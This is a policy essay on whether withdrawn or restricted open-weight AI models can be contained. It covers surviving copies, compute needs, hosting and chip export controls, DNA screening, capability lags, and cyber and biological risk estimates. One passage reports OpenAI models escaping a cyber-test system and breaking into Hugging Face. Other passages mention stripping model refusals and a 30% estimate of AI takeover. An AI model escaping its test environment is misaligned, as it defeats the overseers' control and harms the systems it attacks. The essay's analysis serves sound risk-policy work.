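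The existing cases are good evidence that model weights, like other files, persist once they are public. Copies survived whether the publisher withdrew the weights after a few hours or after almost two years. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hosted OpenAI model with an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a flawed update of its hosted model GPT-4o with the previous version, but it could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues accept that ending official distribution can make a model much less accessible.

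The cases are weaker evidence of how often copies survive, because failed withdrawals attract news coverage, while few people would notice if a publisher deleted an obscure model before anyone had saved it. All five models in the table were popular or notorious, so many people had a reason to keep copies.

Past attempts to withdraw model weights are a poor guide to what a government would do about a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. None of the companies involved is known to have sued people who merely kept a copy, and no police force is known to have searched for copies. In an emergency, a government could order every large host to remove the file at once, and hosts that now wait for complaints would probably look for copies themselves. Many holders might willingly delete theirs, whereas few had any reason to delete Stable Diffusion. But malicious people would also learn from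 the publicity which model to look for.

Nobody measured how much people used any of these models before and after its withdrawal. Even for GPT-4chan, which Hugging Face blocked within days, we do not know whether the block prevented any abusive posts.

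## Where model weights differ, and which points of control remain

Developers who withdrew an AI model failed to get back every copy, as the film studios did with DeCSS. But model weights differ from an exploit, a DVD program or a gun design in several ways that affect what people can do with a surviving copy. Most of these differences make weights harder to deal with. The main exception is that the largest models need hardware that very few people own.

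| | EternalBlue | DeCSS | Printed-gun files | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Breaking into Windows computers | Decrypting DVDs, to copy or to watch | Making a gun or gun part | Thousands, most of them lawful |
| Possible fix | One patch | None for discs already sold | None | None for the model, some for its targets |
| Effect of changing the file | Still needs the same flaw | Same result in fewer lines | Much better guns | Removes refusals or adds skills |
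| What else the user needs | A computer and an unpatched target | A disc drive and a DVD | A printer, other parts and ammunition | A laptop or many costly chips, depending on size |
| Use to defenders | Testing their own networks | None for the studios | Little beyond police tests | Considerable |

### Many uses and no single flaw

EternalBlue did one thing, so as soon as it leaked, Microsoft and security firms could work out which computers were in danger. Nobody can work out in the same way everything that a general-purpose model puts at risk. The same weights can translate a letter, correct a program or help write a convincing scam, and some harmful uses may come to light only after release.

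A ban would also harm lawful users. The order against DeCSS deprived some Linux users of a way to watch their own DVDs, but an order against a popular model would affect far more people. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over a billion times and are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Many of those downloads probably come from automatic systems that fetch the same files repeatedly, but many businesses must still depend on Qwen.

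There is also no single flaw to patch. If attackers use a model to find a flaw in a web server, the server's maker can patch it, but the model may then find a flaw in another program. The model's developer can publish a safer version, but this helps much less than a patch, because potential victims can install a patch themselves, whereas a safer model protects them only if the attackers choose to use it.

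Criminals altered WannaCry within days, but none of their changes could make EternalBlue work on a patched machine. Changes to a model have no such limit. Users can remove its refusals, train it further on specialised material or connect it to other software, so a pre-release test may underestimate what people will eventually do with the model.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, by training them further or distilling their answers into a new model. That is a fair reason not to treat closed models as safe, but their providers can at least refuse to train them on suspicious material.

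### What it takes to copy and run a large model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists it among four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. If a model of this class has 2.8 trillion parameters and its developer stores each one in 4 bits, or half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes, small enough for a portable disk. Downloading it at one gigabit a second would take just over three hours.

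Running the model is much harder, because the computer needs quick access to all the weights. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1.4 terabytes takes 18 of them. The calculation below leaves out the extra memory that a model needs while it runs.

| Parameters | File size at 4 bits each | Download at one gigabit a second | H100 chips needed to hold it |
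|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | 32 seconds | None, since a good laptop is enough |
| 750 billion | 375 gigabytes | 50 minutes | 5 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 3 hours 7 minutes | 18 |

Buying 18 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $540,000, excluding servers, which few individuals could afford. But renting them at an illustrative $3 an hour each would cost $54 an hour, which would not deter someone who needed the model for one weekend. A patient user could also run some large models on cheaper equipment. ChinaTalk explains that many Chinese developers use a design in which only a small fraction of the model is active at any moment, and a computer can keep the rest in slower memory.

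Small models avoid the problem, though they are usually less capable. The hardware gap may also narrow. In November 2026 Zhipu (Z.AI) released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters with only 750 billion. If that is true, a user needs about five chips for work that used to take 18. Zhipu sells the model, so its claim needs independent testing.

### Download sites and hosting companies

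A government that wanted to restrict a published model would probably start with Hugging Face, which is an American company. An order to remove the files would affect most businesses and casual users, who have little reason to look elsewhere. It would miss foreign sites, BitTorrent and people who already had the model. The DeCSS injunction and Meta's takedown requests for LLaMA had the same gaps.

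The US government would also need a suitable law. Officials have threatened to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which requires firms to get a licence before exporting certain goods to anyone on it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that this would not stop an American from downloading a listed company's model. He adds that the export rules generally exempt freely published software, and that sanctions law has an exception for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could pass a new law, although Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech.

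Many people who use an open-weight model never download it, but instead send requests to a company that runs it on its own servers. A government can order that company to stop. According to The National Law Review, Chinese models handle about 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a large service that forwards requests to different models. That figure excludes people who run models themselves, but it suggests that much ordinary use depends on companies that the law could reach.

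Hosting companies can also see what customers ask for. Stout argues that they can therefore prevent misuse at the lowest cost, and he would regulate access to models instead of the weights. His own example suggests that preventing misuse can still be difficult. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach legitimately.

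Pressure on hosting companies should have a similar effect to the lawsuits against 321 Studios and Polymer80. The business may close or become more careful, and customers who lack equipment or skill then have to find another supplier, though anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without one.

### Cloud computing and chips

People without enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider and install the model themselves. The provider knows who is paying but usually not which model the customer runs. Governments could require providers to check customers' identities, as American gun dealers must check the buyers of kits. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer months later, while a kit seller has no control over a kit once it arrives. Identity checks would miss small models, people with their own hardware, stolen accounts and providers in countries that do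 not cooperate.

The United States has begun to regulate rented computing, but for a different purpose. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Chips already in a data centre can need authorisation too if it later starts renting them to those companies.

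Until then, renting computing power had been a way around the export controls on chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had said that a company selling computing power did not export anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The department had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Anyone challenging the rule will probably ask why the department wanted the bill if it already had that authority.

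The rule applies above a threshold of computing power equal to about 750 H100 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. That is enough to run about 40 copies of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in the example. A Chinese company running only one copy would be far below the threshold, and the rule does not cover a criminal in Ohio. The rule targets companies that need many chips, mainly to train new models.

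Restricting chips and distillation may slow the release of new Chinese models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's next large model is already late, partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation. Both reports rest on anonymous sources, and a company may have its own reasons to blame a delay on Washington. But the account is plausible, since Moonshot rents the computers it trains on and prefers foreign providers.

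Chip controls therefore resemble the State Department's 2013 order, which delayed Defense Distributed's next files but left the Liberator online. The controls can delay Kimi K4 but don't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

Export controls on chips can also be avoided by using alternatives they don't cover, as the designer of the FGC-9 avoided European controls on gun barrels by using unregulated parts. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and it is looking for computing power to rent in Europe. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of American export controls on China from 2007. It found that the controls reduced imports of the restricted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

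Smuggling is another gap. In late 2026 the Commerce Department put the company Megaspeed on the Entity List because it suspected that advanced AI chips were reaching China through it. Chris McGuire, a former official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply because it did not cover chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, since a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made. Even if the listing works, it came too late to stop the suspected shipments.

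### Synthetic DNA and other physical inputs

Some harms need materials as well as advice. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus might have to order custom synthetic DNA from a specialised company. The company can check who the customer is and compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms.

A check on DNA orders works whether the customer got instructions from an open-weight model, a hosted model or a textbook, so the authorities do not have to find copies of the weights. It misses orders to companies that do not check, people who have the equipment to make DNA themselves, and anyone who gets a dangerous organism from a laboratory or from nature. The closest precedents are the rules on gun kits and barrels, which also apply to a purchase rather than a file.

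DNA suppliers are better placed to stop dangerous orders than 3D printer makers are to stop gun parts. A printer owner can replace the software meant to block gun parts, but a DNA customer has no control over the supplier's computer. The supplier can also ask about a suspicious order before shipping it, and most laboratories can accept a day's delay. Still, a customer may be able to disguise an order by altering it, as with gun designs, and one missed order could do far more harm than one missed gun part.

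Stout notes that export controls work best on physical technology that governments can identify and isolate. Such controls are useful against biological weapons, which require materials, but not against harms that require none. A person who uses a model to break into computers needs only a computer and a target, so the remaining defences are patches, restricted administrator accounts and the other precautions that limited EternalBlue and NotPetya.

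### The argument over an imperfect ban

The Trump administration set up a voluntary programme in 2026 to review the safety of advanced AI models, but apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy objects to this and thinks developers should have to submit open-weight models to the same safety assessments as hosted ones. He thinks the government should ban any model that fails, but he doesn't want to ban open weights in general.

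MacCarthy expects the objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban. Tony Peng, a reporter on AI, makes this argument, writing that "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy answers that opponents of gun control argue the same way, yet many countries have banned guns and become safer. He argues that banning a model would drive it underground, and that ordinary companies and users would not want to get it there.

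The comparison with guns is weaker than it looks, because gun laws control objects that factories make, dealers sell and police can seize. Model weights are more like gun files, which remained easy to find after the 2013 order. MacCarthy also writes that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it with a large American cloud provider. This is not generally true, since LLaMA spread over BitTorrent and small models run on laptops.

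His main point holds despite these objections, because a ban can reduce harm without stopping everyone. The size of the reduction depends on which users it stops. Suppose that 900 casual users would each do one unit of harm with a model and 100 skilled users would each do 50, for a total of 5,900 units. A ban that stops 80% of the casual users but only 10% of the skilled ones would cut the number of users by 73% but the harm by only 21%. If all 1,000 users did the same amount of harm, the same ban would cut harm by 73%. A ban is therefore more promising against harassment and petty fraud, which many people commit without much effort, than against attacks on power stations by a few capable groups.

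MacCarthy's case is strongest before a release, when an assessment could keep a dangerous American model off the internet and nobody would need to chase copies. But the United States cannot force a developer in China to wait for one. MacCarthy proposes making assessment a condition of selling in the American market and seeking an agreement with China on a few shared dangers, such as biological weapons. The first proposal gives companies like Moonshot some reason to cooperate, since they want American customers, but it would not bind a developer who only wanted to give a model away.

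Nvidia and the other companies that signed the July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights took the opposite view. CBS News reports that they accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find flaws and prepare for attacks. They added that open weights let more people look for problems and fix them.

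Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open-weight models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to hosted models. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was "at least as likely". Both sides could be partly right, since outside researchers can study an open-weight model more closely, but users can remove whatever safeguards the research produces.

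The best evidence for the letter's argument about defence comes from an attack that same month. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers when some of them escaped the test system and broke into Hugging Face. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the providers could not tell whether these came from a victim or an attacker.

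Hugging Face turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. The model went through a log of more than 17,000 events and helped investigators reconstruct the sequence of the attack, identify the stolen login details and separate real damage from decoys. The company said the work took hours instead of days. Hugging Face also did not have to send sensitive data to anyone else.

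Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an incentive to publicise this success, but the account is specific and credible. It does not prove that every defender needs open weights. A provider could have avoided the refusals by giving known security teams a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But that would have required advance approval, which a company under attack may not have, and the data would still have gone to the provider.

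Stout doubts that a subscription at $200 a month can protect billions of devices, and he thinks small open models running locally may be the only affordable way to check them for fraudulent e-mails and signs of intrusion. A provider could offer a cheaper hosted service for such simple tasks. A small local model that detects fraudulent e-mails is also unlikely to fail a safety assessment, so MacCarthy's proposal might not affect most of these uses.

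### American and Chinese export rules

Both governments signalled in July 2026 that they might restrict open-weight models. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 through large-scale distillation of an American model. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then threatened sanctions. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. The American complaint was mainly about theft, not how people might use the weights, so it would not have applied to a K3 built without copied answers, even though that model would have been just as useful to an attacker.

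The November rule abolished the only US export control written specifically for model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It did not restrict open weights. The abolished control dated from January 2025 and applied only to closed models, and the government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing that control. American policy now concentrates on chips and computing power, in line with Khawam's argument about chokepoints. The Commerce Department can presumably still send a company a private letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

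China has moved towards controlling the weights themselves. On 16 October its commerce ministry published a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. It would cover any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, since the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. A developer could also stay below the second by building a smaller model. GLM-5.4 would fall well below it, even if it performs as well as Z.AI claims.

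The ministry said it wanted to keep such technology from "non-state actors or malicious entities" who might attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk thinks the controls on large models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. The draft fits either purpose. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, as Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, and a provider that runs the model can watch for misuse and keep the weights secret. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated the use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

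The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not recall weights that a developer had published before the final rules. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release large models quickly. Later open releases might also face little obstacle. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, so exports could go ahead once the company had registered them. The government would at least learn about a model through registration before its weights were public, while it could still order the developer to withhold them.

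## How long a released model stays dangerous

Copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded will work as well in 2030 as they do now. But they could become more or less dangerous, because attackers will have better tools, potential victims may have better defences, and newer models may make the old ones irrelevant.

### Harmful value and marginal risk

A model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could do by other means, can fall even if the model remains just as useful for causing harm.

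Suppose, using invented figures, that people with older tools would do 300 units of harm a year, and that a new open-weight model, A, raises this to 500, so A's marginal risk is 200 units. Six months later, another developer releases B, which is just as capable. If every copy of A then vanished, its users would switch to B and still do 500 units of harm. A's marginal risk is now zero, but its harmful value is unchanged because anyone with a copy can do as much with it as before.

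B's marginal risk is also zero, since A is already out. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would prevent no harm, although the two models together add 200 units a year. If B would have been released anyway, A's release brought the harm forward by six months, adding 100 units.

The result depends on what a developer compares its model with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing it with existing tools and with proprietary models. The framework was written for Concordia AI, an AI-safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. If a proprietary model's provider blocks dangerous requests and bans accounts, that model is a misleading baseline, because an open-weight model of equal ability still adds risk.

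Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound. If each of ten successive releases lets people do 5% more harm than the one before, the harm they can do rises by 63% in total, although every developer could call its own contribution minor. Comparing each new model with a fixed starting point would reveal the total increase.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. A short lag can therefore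 go with a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

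AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at cyberattacks even when it was new. The simulated networks lacked active defenders. AISI warns that these results support no inferences about other capabilities, so they don't show how far open models trail in biology.

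| Published | Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Two Chinese models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The first and last rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the lag is growing again.

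Open models may take longer to match the closed models of April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

### Time to prepare

These lags measure how long defenders have to prepare before people can download a model of a given ability. Suppose a closed model can break into a common type of server in January, and the lag is six months. An open-weight model that can do the same appears in July. The danger from open release begins then and lasts as long as any of those servers remain vulnerable. Closed models will be more capable by July, but that reduces the danger only if defenders use them to protect themselves.

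The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use the delay to prepare, because they cannot keep a fixed level of ability scarce for long: the cost of matching it falls quickly once someone has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, not only trying to stop its spread.

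Tse and colleagues apply this idea to release decisions. In their framework, a model may be too dangerous to release now but acceptable later, when society is better protected. A developer can wait for those protections before publishing the weights. If it publishes the weights earlier, everyone is exposed until the protections exist.

### What users can add to an old model

Further training can make a released model more capable. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. In principle, anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 could have done the same. Few people have Z.ai's staff and computing power, but if one capable team did the work and posted the result, anyone could download it.

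Users can also get more from an unchanged model by giving it better tools and more time. The security firm Lyptus Research let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use up to ten million tokens, or pieces of text, instead of two million. The Decoder reports that the model could then complete hacking tasks that take a person 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. That model is closed, but the same approach could work with open ones.

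An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude Opus 4.6 run. At advertised prices, one run on AISI's simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus. V4-Pro is weaker and may fail at the same step every time, but if the outcome depends partly on luck, the attacker may need only one of those 70 runs to succeed.

Cheaper hardware lets more people run a model of a given size, but progress in small models probably matters more. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best closed models by a year or less. So a home computer may soon be able to run a different model with a capability that needs a rack of chips today.

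Defenders benefit from some of the same changes. They can practise against the tools attackers would use, as Tse and colleagues point out, which should improve detection. A developer may also stop offering a dangerous model and publish a safer replacement. AISI suggests in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that this could make the old model obsolete sooner. Ordinary users, who want the better model, would be more likely to switch than people who want the old one because it is dangerous.

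### Patching software faster than attackers can use it

The best evidence that newer models can help defenders comes from Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February 2026, 14 of them severe, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then got access to the more capable Mythos Preview. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

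An attacker with an older open-weight model can no longer use those flaws against an updated copy of Firefox. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That may be true of Firefox, which has a large security team and updates itself on most computers. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better models and Mozilla's improved techniques for using them, and a smaller project might not be able to develop such techniques.

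Many other projects struggle to keep up. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic used AI to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws. By 22 May 2026, the maintainers had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Some of the reports were presumably recent, so the share should have risen since, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow the pace of its reports. A patch also protects nobody until users install it, and the programmer jyn considers installation the hardest part.

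Models can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview studied 18 recent Firefox patches and built eight working exploits without human help. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before the update reaches users. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before users could install the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce the time attackers have by sending out updates sooner after publishing the code.

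A longer lag between open and closed models helps software companies find and fix old flaws in advance. It does much less for organisations that install updates slowly. In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but TechInformed notes that private companies do not have to comply.

### Slower defences against biological misuse

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models already outperform experts with doctorates on written tests of biological knowledge that involve answering open-ended questions, drafting laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. These results do not show that a beginner could make a dangerous virus with a model's help, since laboratory work also takes materials and practical skill.

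Toner lists defences including broader vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. All take longer to put in place than a software update. A vaccine has to pass trials, factories must make enough doses, and people must agree to take it. Screening may be the quickest because it needs neither trials nor factories.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a software fix takes two months to develop and install and a vaccine programme takes 36. With a six-month lag before open release, the software fix is ready four months early, but people go without the vaccine for 30 months after the release. If the lag shrinks to three months, the fix is still ready in time, but the wait for the vaccine grows to 33 months. Delaying a release by a few months therefore helps most with defences that are nearly finished. Work on vaccines and stockpiles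 has to begin years before a dangerous model appears.

Biology does offer one advantage, because developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data before release. AISI reports that this filtering can resist attempts to retrain the model more than ten times as well as safeguards added later. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when developers remove an entire scientific field, and doubt whether it can separate offensive hacking from closely related defensive skills. Filtering cannot help with models that are already public.

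### Will defenders use the time?

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders time to strengthen their systems first, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026). In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

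Partners can test a model in two weeks, but most organisations need longer to respond. If the number of vulnerable machines halves every 30 days, owners would patch only 28% of them in two weeks. The two weeks followed months in which closed models had already displayed similar abilities, but a small hospital could not use Mythos Preview during those months unless Anthropic or one of its partners chose to help.

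WannaCry gives reason to doubt that defenders will act even when they have a patch and time to install it. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, though they would also be targets. A warning helps only if the organisations that receive it have the staff and money to act.

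The buffer may also shrink or disappear. Defenders would have no warning period if a company published a model as good as any closed one, or if thieves leaked a closed model's weights. Toner also warns that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and holding back the next model would not help then. She favours modest delays to open releases and better forecasts of dangerous abilities, but accepts that her approach could fail if AI improves very quickly.

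### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Few people have quantified the harm from releasing a highly capable model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. This estimate is relative to a world where nobody releases such models and closed ones have strong safeguards.

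Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people. The essay puts that added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At 0.1%, the expected toll is 30,000 deaths a year. An expected toll of 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%, or pandemics deadlier on average than COVID-19.

| Added yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million | Expected deaths a year |
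|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |

The essay calls the figure very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people would attempt such an attack. A reader replied that terrorists rarely seem to choose the methods that would do the most damage, which suggests a lower number. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low. One widely reported attack could also inspire others.

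The essay suggests that much better DNA screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, which would still leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

The essay does not recommend campaigning against such releases. Its author puts the chance that AI systems seize control from humans at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. Without that benefit, the author would consider the releases harmful on balance. The benefit is doubtful, since one reader found little sign that safety researchers were using the largest open-weight models.

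The estimate compares having any such models available with having none. Once one is public, a second of equal ability adds almost nothing to the expected deaths, and deleting only one of the two would prevent almost none. It will also take a long time to learn from experience whether the estimate is wrong, because even if the added chance is 0.33% a year, there is a 97% chance that no such pandemic will happen in the first ten years.
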